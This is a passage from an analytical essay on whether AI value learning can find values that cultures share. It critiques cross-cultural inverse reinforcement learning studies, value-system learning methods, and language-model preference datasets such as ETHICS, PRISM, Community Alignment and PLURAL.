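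Finally, the experimenter must be able to choose the mazes. Nobody can assign societies their circumstances, and several circumstances often change together. Suppose the amount people share equals a × risk + b × teaching, where risk is how unreliable the food supply is and teaching is how strongly parents praise generosity. If teaching equals risk in each society, the data determine a + b but not a and b separately, and adding more societies with the same pattern would not change this.

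Studying migrants may not solve this problem, even though they bring their values to new circumstances. Hadza who had moved camp gave about as much honey as their new neighbours, so their giving may reflect the new camp's norm more than any values they brought with them.

### Different values or different acts

Philosophers have long argued about this problem. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks "the same thing" bad that another thinks good (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, 2021). In 1939, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker questioned whether the two people are really judging the same thing.

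In *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Ragsdale explains Duncker's argument using Duncker's example of interest on loans. In Biblical times, people mostly borrowed because they were in need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them, and this counted as the sin of usury. In a capitalist economy, borrowers often use loans to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker saw these as "two different meanings of money-lending", each with its own appropriate valuation. By meaning he meant the features of the situation that matter to the person acting. He thought the relation between an act's meaning and its value might be the same everywhere. Zinken and Costall, in *Diversity and Invariance in Human Social Action*, use his idea to study how people act in different languages and cultures.

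Ragsdale asked people to rank values in a survey and then explain what they meant by them. One person who ranked "equality" first meant something very different by it from another who ranked it last. Duncker would expect this difference, but the rankings could also have influenced the explanations, because somebody who has just put equality last has a reason to describe it unfavourably.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt accepted that a disagreement is basic only if two groups give an act the same meaning and still judge it differently. He thought he had found such a case in his research among the Hopi of Arizona, which he described in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults generally did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded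 that the Hopi and people in his own society probably had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

A defender of Duncker can reply that the Hopi may have had an understanding of the play that Brandt missed because they could not easily put it into words. Some of them did remark on how hard his questions were. But claims about meanings that nobody has discovered cannot be tested any more than claims about dispositions that nobody expresses. Some proposed meanings also contain the value judgement they are supposed to explain. Ragsdale traces the dispute over abortion to whether people consider the fetus fully human, but for many people "fully human" already implies a right to life. Similarly, saying that the Hopi saw birds as unimportant would only restate their attitude.

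A better test would be to change a belief and see whether the judgement changes too. If people approve of the rough play because they think birds feel nothing, evidence that birds feel pain should make them disapprove. If they learn about the pain and still approve, their disagreement with Brandt is not about that fact. Without such tests, attributing differences in behaviour to beliefs and circumstances instead of values, as Duncker does, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A machine that always made this assumption would find the same values everywhere.

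### Sharing meat and keeping crops

In a hypothetical community, people share hunted meat widely but keep most of their garden crops within the household. They might hold different values about the two foods, believing that meat belongs to everybody and crops belong to whoever grew them. Or they might have a single disposition to make up for other people's bad luck but not for their lack of effort.

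Luck matters much more in hunting than in gardening. A hunter who succeeds on one day in five comes home with nothing on 80% of days, however hard he works. If ten such hunters share their meat and their luck is independent, all ten fail on only 11% of days. A household with few yams, by contrast, has often planted few.

Suppose luck accounts for 90% of the differences in how much meat households obtain and 20% of the differences in their crops. If people have a single disposition to share a fraction of their food equal to 0.8 times the part due to luck, they share 72% of their meat and 16% of their crops. Two separate values, 0.72 for meat and 0.16 for crops, fit these choices equally well. The single disposition isn't clearly simpler, because it requires one value and two facts about luck instead of two values.

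The deciding measurement is how much people share when the role of luck changes but the food stays the same.

| Food | Part due to luck | Shared if each food has its own value | Shared if there is one disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunted meat | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Garden crops | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Crops after hail destroys some gardens | 90% | 16% | 72% |
| Meat from reliable traps | 20% | 72% | 16% |

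Like a second maze, the hail puts the same people in a new situation before their values have had much time to change. Comparing a hunting society with a gardening society would be much less useful, because their food, luck and perhaps values all differ.

The researcher would also have to ask villagers how much they blame each household for its shortage. If villagers believe that hail strikes people who have offended their ancestors, they may give the victims nothing, even though they are disposed to help households that are not to blame. A researcher who counted the hail as bad luck would then wrongly reject that disposition as the explanation for their choices.

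Self-interest could produce the same pattern as the single disposition, because selfish people would also share risky food if they expected others to share with them later. To test this, the researcher could check whether people who will never be able to repay the help, such as an elderly widow living alone, receive as much as others with the same losses.

### Preferences without reasons

A complete list of these villagers' preferences before the hail would include sharing meat over keeping it and keeping crops over sharing them, but nothing about luck. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as a stand-in for values. They call preference a *thin* concept because it only ranks one option above another. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model without those is unlikely to extend the preferences to new situations in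 ways people would endorse.

Many of these reasons involve *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate something. An example is "greedy", the word for people in Sierra Leone who refuse to share a large catch. To apply the word after a hailstorm, a machine would need information about whether villagers consider a family greedy for keeping its yams when the neighbours have lost theirs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the usual mathematical form of preferences. If somebody buys ten apples and then two oranges, a higher value for apples could explain the purchases, but a function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence could too. Reward functions that add up a score for each moment cannot easily represent promises, because whether a hunter should hand over a leg of meat today may depend on what he promised last month. Some options may also be impossible to rank. A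 person choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may have no preference but still not regard the two as equally good. If researchers make this person choose anyway, a reward model will treat the answer like any other comparison.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest a model in which people first evaluate the options by several separate concepts, then weigh the results against each other where they can, and finally decide. A villager dividing a harvest, for example, might first consider need, luck and ownership separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may contain too little information to recover these concepts. They suggest that large language models could supply approximate meanings for them, since these models have learned from text how people use evaluative words.

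A simpler solution would be to keep the reward function and add features such as need and luck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this still assumes people can always trade one value off against another. They add that judging whether an action is helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person is trying to do. Features would probably be enough for the meat and crops, provided somebody thought to include luck, but they would work less well for promises or for choices that people cannot rank.

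Asking people for their reasons has problems too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention some psychological theories in which reasons usually justify people's actions rather than cause them. For example, a villager might sincerely say that only greedy people keep their yams after a hailstorm, but still keep her own.

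## Experiments in which machines learn altruism from cultural groups

The villagers and their hailstorm are hypothetical, but researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the behaviour of real cultural groups. For *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recruited 190 adults in the United States who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. The participants played a video game in which helping another player left them worse off, and a computer then inferred a reward function for each group. The researchers expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist than Whites.

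### A kitchen with a longer walk

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. A chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl with the soup and delivers it for 10 points. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen and much further away in the right one. The chef on the left can put an onion on a counter between the kitchens, which saves the other chef a walk but takes time the left chef could have spent making soup.

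Participants played three 60-second rounds, on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. They didn't know that a computer program controlled the other chef. When the program was on the right, it called for help each time it passed the counter empty-handed. In Round 2, it gave onions to a random half of the participants and nothing to the rest.

In Round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped substantially. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing. In Round 3, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It may have persisted, but the firm evidence for it comes from one minute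 of play.

Being helped had a clearer effect. Participants who received onions in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as they had in Round 1. Those who received none hardly changed, even though they had also just experienced the longer walk, so having been worse off was apparently not enough to make people share more.

The two groups differed in gender as well as culture. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones. Men also shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues describe this difference as twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. If men gave 0.20 more onions per soup than women, the imbalance would produce about half of the gap between the groups. The researchers still found a significant difference between the groups after controlling for gender. But they divided the training data by group without adjusting for gender, so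 the machine trained on Latino participants also learned from a higher proportion of men.

The measure depends partly on skill. A player who gives away one onion scores 0.5 after delivering two soups and 0.25 after delivering four. Sharing also cost participants no money, because they received the same payment however many soups they delivered. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if helping cost money.

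### From onions to rewards

For training, the researchers used every trip in Round 1 that began with a participant picking up an onion and ended with the onion in the participant's own pot or on the shared counter. Of these 2,958 trips, 476 ended at the counter. They described each moment with 18 numbers, which recorded, for instance, the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion. A neural network converted these numbers into a reward.

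The algorithm adjusted the rewards separately for each group, so that an agent seeking them would end up in each situation about as often as that group's participants had. For comparison, the researchers also trained one agent only on trips to the counter and another only on trips to the pot. They report these rewards and later used them in a different task.

| Training data | Reward when the other has the resource | Reward when the agent has the resource |
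|---|---|---|
| Only trips to the player's own pot | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only trips to the shared counter | 1 | 1 |

In the kitchen, the first column shows the reward for an onion in the other chef's hands, and the second shows the reward for onions in the player's own pot. The first reward is more than three times as high for Latino participants as for White participants, although the Latino participants shared less than twice as much. The rewards are therefore a poor measure of how much more altruistic one group was.

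It is also unclear what the first column measures. Each recorded trip stops when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. If the other chef was holding an onion during a trip, that onion must have come from the distant store or from earlier help. The learned reward could therefore partly reflect what the other chef happened to be doing when participants decided to share.

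To summarise each agent's altruism, the researchers calculated a *sharing ratio*. They rescaled the rewards, averaged them over the steps of a trip to the counter, and divided that average by the one for a trip to the pot. The ratio was highest for the agent trained only on sharing, followed by the agents trained on data from Latino participants, data from White participants, and trips to the pot, in that order. Even the last agent had a ratio above zero, because both kinds of trip involve some of the same rewarded situations, such as holding an onion.

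### New kitchens and a new task

The researchers next tested the two groups' reward functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. These results are weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be, because the same two reward functions produced all of them. The researchers compared the agents only with each other, so the results don't show whether people would share as predicted in the new kitchens.

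In the other test, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit of money to a poorer agent at each step. Both agents' expenses averaged 1.2 units per step. The donor's income averaged about 1.25 units per step, barely enough to cover its expenses, while the poorer agent's was about 0.25. The donor earned a reward of 1 for having money, lost 1 when its balance reached zero, and earned 0.08 or 0.27 when the other agent had money.

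These numbers largely determine the outcome. Suppose donating a unit keeps the poorer agent from running out of money for one more step, but might leave the donor without money for one step. The donor then risks losing 2, its usual reward plus the penalty, to gain 0.08 or 0.27. Donating is worthwhile if the donor's chance of running out is below 4% for the agent trained on White participants, or 13.5% for the one trained on Latino participants.

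As expected, the agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, even when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the probabilities of the expenses. Both agents tended to donate more when they had plenty and the recipient had run out. But no people performed this task. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ as the agents did, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

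The agents also didn't discover that money in one task resembles onions in the other. The researchers made this connection by hand, treating both as a "resource". The network also gave a higher reward for an onion on the counter when trained on data from Latino participants, and the researchers could instead have translated this as "I have given something away". An agent with that reward would donate even to a millionaire. Both translations fit the cooking game, where the person who receives the onion always has the longer walk.

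People may not connect onions with donations either. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how people treat the same money, a reward learned from onions may be a poor predictor of donations.

### Sympathy, fairness and returned favours

A participant might have shared an onion because they felt sympathy for a struggling chef, wanted to make up for the unfair kitchens, or were simply asked. The game does not separate these motives, because the chef who asked for help always had the longer walk. In Round 1, participants could not have been repaying earlier help, but they could still have hoped for a favour later.

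The effect of being helped is just as hard to interpret. The researchers chose at random whom to help, so the help probably caused the increase in sharing. But participants might have been returning a favour, copying what they had seen, or inferring that sharing was expected.

The reward functions cannot show whether people wanted to return favours or equalise scores. They are based only on Round 1, so they contain no information about returning favours. Both chefs' scores were on the screen but not among the 18 numbers used to calculate rewards, so a wish for equal scores could influence the rewards only indirectly. The researchers suggest that the reward functions may implicitly capture fairness. In the donation task, however, an agent earns the same reward whether it has 99 units and the other agent has 1 or each has 50.

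Small changes to the game would be more informative. If the chef with the longer walk started 50 points ahead, players who wanted equal scores would have no reason to share, but sympathetic players might still want to save that chef the walk. If a newcomer replaced the helpful chef in Round 3, researchers could see whether participants repay only the person who helped them. If the disadvantaged chef never called for help, they could measure how much sharing depends on being asked.

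### Reading the table for common values

In a University of Washington article about the study, senior author Rajesh Rao says, "We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems." He suggests that a company could instead fine-tune a model on a particular culture's values before using it there. Training a separate agent on each group suits that aim. The researchers weren't looking for common values, and their method doesn't estimate what the groups share.

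The reward of 1 that both groups in the table have for their own resource is weak evidence of a common value. It probably reflects how the researchers scaled the rewards, since the agent trained only on onions that players gave away has the same figure. A high reward for filling one's own pot would be unsurprising anyway, because all players were told to make as much soup as possible.

The more interesting result is that both groups have a positive reward for the other's resource, as one would expect if both had some concern for others but to different degrees. However, the table gives no margins of error, and 0.08 is close to the zero of the agent that never shared. A positive group average also doesn't mean everyone in the group cares. In both groups, the standard deviation of sharing was larger than the average, which suggests that some people shared a lot and many shared little or nothing.

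We can also infer almost nothing about a third group from these two. If 0.08 and 0.27 were exact values from two randomly chosen cultures, and values across cultures followed a bell curve, the 95% range for another culture would run from about −1.9 to 2.3, which covers everything from intense spite to caring about others more than oneself. These two groups weren't a random sample of cultures either, since everyone lived in the same country.

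### The meaning of a value and its weight

Someone who never shares onions may not care about helping, or may not see sharing onions as help. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities. They define a value's *grounding* as its meaning in a particular setting, and a person's *value system* as the importance that person gives to each value.

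In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. These scores are the grounding. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower. Someone who saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the driver cared more about sustainability.

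The method first learns the grounding from comparisons of how well different courses of action serve each value. It then uses IRL to find the weights that best explain what an agent does. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters, who balanced professional practice against saving as many lives as possible, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. None of the data came from people, and when learning the weights, the method had access to the simulated agents' complete policies, which no observer of real people would have.

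The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly but was less successful with the drivers. These are the results for one of them.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actual weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learned weights led to the same routes as the actual ones, apart from ties, but wrongly implied that the driver cared about sustainability. Faster roads tended to use less fuel, so the driver's choices weren't enough to determine the two weights separately.

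The method also assumes that everyone has roughly the same grounding, an assumption that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say may not hold in multicultural societies. This is a serious limitation for cross-cultural research. If researchers used equal shares as the grounding of fairness everywhere, a village that understood fairness as proportionality would seem to care less about it than other villages, even if it cared just as much.

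Related work has learned the value systems of groups instead of individuals. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses human data on choices between train journeys. Its algorithm learns one grounding for everyone and sorts people into groups with similar weights. A separate value system for each person would fit the choices best, but a single one would be simplest, so the algorithm looks for a compromise. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to sequences of decisions but tests it only in simulated environments.

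These groups come from people's choices and need not match cultures. This could be an advantage, since people within a society often differ more from each other than societies do. If the same groups appeared in every country, a machine that adapted only to a person's nationality would miss much of the variation. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) similarly estimates individual value systems from survey answers and combines them into several group agreements. It does so because a single consensus may represent people poorly when their values differ.

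### An experiment with many societies

None of these studies tests whether values learned in some cultures predict behaviour in another. Such an experiment would need many societies that are not closely related, and several tasks in each. With 100 people per society and as much individual variation as in the cooking game, a society's average sharing would have a standard error of about 0.025 onions per soup. That is about a quarter of the 0.10 difference between Latino and White participants, so adding societies would help more than adding people to each one.

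The tasks should look different but involve similar choices, such as sharing food, lending a tool and helping with work. Within each task, researchers would separately vary how much the helper gives up, how much the other person benefits, who was to blame for the disadvantage, and whether the other person had helped before. They would also let participants do harm, for instance by taking an onion from the other chef. Physical tasks with real stakes would be better than a video game, because familiarity with video games varies between societies.

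One model would then describe every society:

utility of helping = −own cost + c × other's gain + f × reduction in inequality + r × earlier help + n × local approval

The weights c, f, r and n stand for sympathy, fairness, reciprocity and conformity, and the model would estimate them hierarchically. Researchers would measure local approval separately for each action, because norms can change with the situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes critics who, for this reason, consider inverse reinforcement learning insufficient on its own.

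People in each society would also have to say what they regarded as a gain, a loss or an unfair division. Before seeing the choices, researchers should decide how to translate these answers into the terms of the formula. Otherwise they could pick whichever translation made the societies look most alike.

The model could then face increasingly difficult tests.

| Left out when fitting the model | What accurate predictions would support |
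|---|---|
| Some people in each society | The model describes these societies in these tasks |
| One task in every society | The weights apply beyond a particular task |
| One society in every task | Societies respond to these tasks in similar ways |
| One society and one task everywhere | Societies have something in common that extends to new situations |

In the last test, the model would have to predict, for example, how people in an unfamiliar society lend tools after learning only how people elsewhere share food and work. It would have to beat the same simple baselines as in any held-out culture test. Even if sympathy had a positive weight in each of 30 randomly chosen societies, up to about 10% of all societies could still be exceptions at the 95% confidence level.

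Researchers could also measure how many choices from a new society the model needs before it predicts that society well, and compare this with the number needed by a model trained from scratch. If the model needed just as many after learning from the other 29 societies, the supposedly shared weights would be of little use to a machine.

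## Preference datasets used to train language models

An experiment with 30 societies would be slow and expensive. Developers of language models already have far more human judgements than such an experiment would produce, because they train chatbots on people's comparisons of possible answers. A researcher looking for common values could start with these comparisons. How much the researcher can learn depends on who made the comparisons, which answers they could choose from, and what the developers did when people disagreed.

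### Keeping the cases people agree on

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, looked for shared values by discarding examples that people disagreed about. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Online workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

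The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In one task, they ranked scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them. Their agreement could come from a common norm as easily as from a disposition. In another task, they named a role and listed reasonable and unreasonable duties for it. For a high-school teacher, giving students feedback was reasonable and cooking them dinner was not, but cooking dinner might be part of the job at a boarding school in another country. Filtering for agreement cannot remove a norm that all three countries share, because nobody in the sample would object to it.

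The filter also removes useful evidence. In the earlier example of two communities that share meat, it would keep the condemnation of the hoarder and discard the dispute about how to divide the kill, even though the dispute shows what each community considers fair. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contested scenarios to test whether models were less certain about these than about clear ones. Given one scenario of each kind, the best of three models would have been less certain about the contested one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those models are very old, but the result shows that a system can learn many agreed verdicts without learning where people disagree.

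Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the everyday morality labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. Indian and Western judgements probably agree less than this in general, because the researchers had already removed the scenarios people disagreed about.

### Recording who chose what

Later datasets preserve disagreement between people by recording who made each choice. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released one, PRISM, in 2024, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues compare both with an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

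| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links choices to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | 0 | 0 | 2,582 |

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but most of these countries supplied very few. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) reports that over 40% came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while India and Japan supplied nine people each and Brazil one. *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao et al., 2025) used PRISM's profiles to score language models by country, and GPT-4o scored 5.6% for Brazil. That equals one success in 18 questions, and the method produced about 16 questions per person, so the score may well be based on a single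 Brazilian. Liang and colleagues warn that their results don't represent nations.

Community Alignment has annotators in fewer countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), but many more in each. They chose among four answers at each step of a conversation and wrote every prompt after the first. In 44% of the comparisons, they also explained their choice. These explanations could help researchers learn the reasons behind a preference, which the choice alone doesn't record, if people know their own reasons.

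### Answers that are too much alike

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' usual answers differ enough to reveal people's preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

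Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1 and averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used another model to score the answers on the same scales.

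People's scores varied widely around the middle in all five countries. The models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted toward tradition and survival.

Some of the variation among people must be noise. Each person answered only about seven prompts per dimension, so the average for someone choosing at random among the three selected answers would vary by about 0.15 in either direction. But noise cannot explain why all the models were in the same corner, which is the problem for a preference dataset.

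Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose the reward for an answer is

r = a × clarity + b × faith

where b is positive for people who want the religious answer and negative for people who dislike it. If neither of two answers mentions religion, b multiplies zero in both and disappears from r_A − r_B. With a = 1 and one answer a point clearer, people choose the clearer one 73% of the time whether b is 3, 0 or −3. A million such comparisons would leave b unknown. Adding an equally clear answer with a faith score of 1 would reveal it at once, since people with b = 3 would choose it over the secular one 95% of the time and people with b = −3 only 5% of the time.

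Developers usually generate the options by asking a model for several independent answers, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that favoured survival. More randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for four answers at once and told the model that they should "represent diverse values". This method, which they call *negatively correlated sampling*, raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

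The researchers tested the effect on training with PRISM's prompts. A judge model picked whichever answer better fitted a given value, and they trained other models on these choices. With ordinary answers, even those PRISM had collected from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that a consistent preference becomes learnable but doesn't show that the method captures what people want.

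Varied answers help reveal differences between people, and they are also needed to reveal shared dispositions. If every candidate answer to the grieving user is kind, the comparisons cannot show that people everywhere want kindness. Asking a model for diverse values probably produces several respectable positions and few callous ones. A dataset could therefore separate religious from secular users very well but contain almost no evidence of the sympathy they share.

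### Comparisons written by language models

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the difficulty of recruiting annotators by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what they ought to pursue, and left out those about personal habits or the state of the world. For PLURAL, they selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's population by sex, age and education.

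A language model received one person's profile and their answers to one group of questions. It wrote five dilemmas the person might bring to a chatbot, each with an answer the person should prefer and one they should reject. A model then expanded both answers into typical chatbot advice. The reported total is about 500,000 comparisons, although five dilemmas for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000.

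The first of three evaluations tested whether the data still distinguished countries. A simple classifier correctly picked a respondent's country out of five 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic comparisons. The respondents within each country also remained about as varied as before.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared its advice on 900 dilemmas with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of middle managers that measures nine cultural dimensions. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). However, the models got worse on humane orientation, which is relevant to this topic because it covers how far a society encourages people to be fair, generous and kind.

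In a blind comparison, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan picked the fine-tuned model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time, but the result for Brazil alone, 58%, was not statistically significant. They picked it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time overall, which was also not significant. The main question was which answer was more typical of their country's values, so an answer that repeated a stereotype people believe about their own country would have scored well. The researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most, which makes differences easier to see than in ordinary use.

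None of these evaluations fully separates the survey respondents' values from what the generating model added. In one dilemma, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred answer is that the worker should not join, because they could lose their job, could report the danger through official channels, and would find a confrontation stressful. Survey respondents only ticked a box, so they gave none of these reasons and might have opposed strikes out of respect for authority or loyalty to an employer. A model trained on this dilemma would learn the generating model's guess about the respondents' reasons.

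The generating model was also given the respondent's country and may have drawn on stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem in their classifier test by subtracting the content of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, which cancels local details that appear in both. The subtraction would not cancel an appeal to family honour that the model added only to the preferred answer because the respondent was Indian. When the researchers checked 50 comparisons by hand, 98% agreed with the survey answers, though one Japanese scenario involved a cannabis shop, which would be illegal there.

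Their best evidence on how much the survey answers contribute comes from data generated without them. They used the same procedure with short descriptions of invented Indian characters. Training on about 5,000 of these comparisons reduced the error for India by 7.0%, while the same number from PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%. The survey answers therefore seem to contribute a good deal, but the descriptions alone produced nearly two fifths of that improvement. A more direct test would give the generating model an Indian profile with a Japanese respondent's answers. If the answers shape the data, the result should resemble Japan's.

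Comparisons written by a model may also be more consistent than human ones. For MVPBench, GPT-4o wrote each question along with one answer that fitted the user's stated preferences and one that contradicted them. Liang and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised a model's score from 44.08% to over 99.60%. Human choices are rarely so predictable, and such a high score suggests that the preferred answers shared an easily recognised feature.

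After training on PLURAL, the models for different countries were much more alike than the countries themselves, showing only about 18% of the spread between the countries' GLOBE profiles. A different training method on the same data preserved 30%. Much of the similarity therefore comes from how the models learn, and it would be a mistake to read it as a common human core.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

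The choice of annotators changes the resulting model even when everyone rates the same answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were vicious. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings and probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the five-point scale.

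Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and so did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on women's ratings would therefore still hide much of the disagreement among women.

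How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference than whose ratings they used.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous cases, much as ETHICS keeps only cases with high agreement, had by far the smallest effect, perhaps partly because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers and so little data was left. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, though, because averaging worked much better than using the first person's rating, and both left one rating per answer. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. However, their experiment measures how well a model learns to avoid toxic language, and a less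 toxic model isn't necessarily closer to the raters' values.

### What a pooled score puts first

A single reward model gives each answer one score, even when people disagree about which answer is better. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways that are not in the model's data, such as religion, the model ranks answers by *Borda count*. This voting rule gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Ranking options by total points is equivalent to ranking them by their average win rate against the others.

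This follows from how the computer fits the scores. Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often. Raising an answer's score improves the fit if the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowering the score improves the fit if the model predicts too many. The best scores therefore make each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score.

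Three replies to the grieving user might be X, which appeals to faith; Y, which is warm and secular; and Z, which is a brisk list of practical steps. In this invented example, 55% of people rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Wins against the others | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (faith) | 55% against Y, 55% against Z | 55% | 0.99 |
| Y (warm, secular) | 45% against X, 100% against Z | 72.5% | 1.52 |
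| Z (brisk) | 45% against X, 0% against Y | 22.5% | 0 |

A majority prefers X to each alternative, but the pooled reward ranks Y first. The fitted scores predict that 63% of people would choose Y over X, when only 45% do. Y comes first because nobody ranks it last, and a company that could offer only one reply might reasonably choose Y for that reason.

Y's high score still isn't evidence of a shared disposition, because it depends on whom the company recruited, as in the lopsided pool of meat choices. If more than two thirds of the recruits had held the first ranking, X would have come first. The score also depends on including Z, the third reply, which nobody likes best; without it, X would score higher than Y. People may also accept Y for unrelated reasons, some because it is gentle and others because it leaves out religion.

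The two groups do agree that Y is better than Z, which might reflect a common wish for warmth. The pooled scores don't distinguish this shared preference from the compromise, because they put Y above both other replies. From the original comparisons, an analyst could see that everybody prefers Y to Z but fewer than half prefer Y to X. To find out whether such agreement holds in every country, the analyst would also need to know where each person lived, so it matters that newer datasets link choices to individuals.

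### Looking for what countries share

ETHICS assumes that agreement within three countries identifies shared values, while Community Alignment and PLURAL measure how preferences differ so that models can adapt to them. None of these papers estimates what countries have in common.

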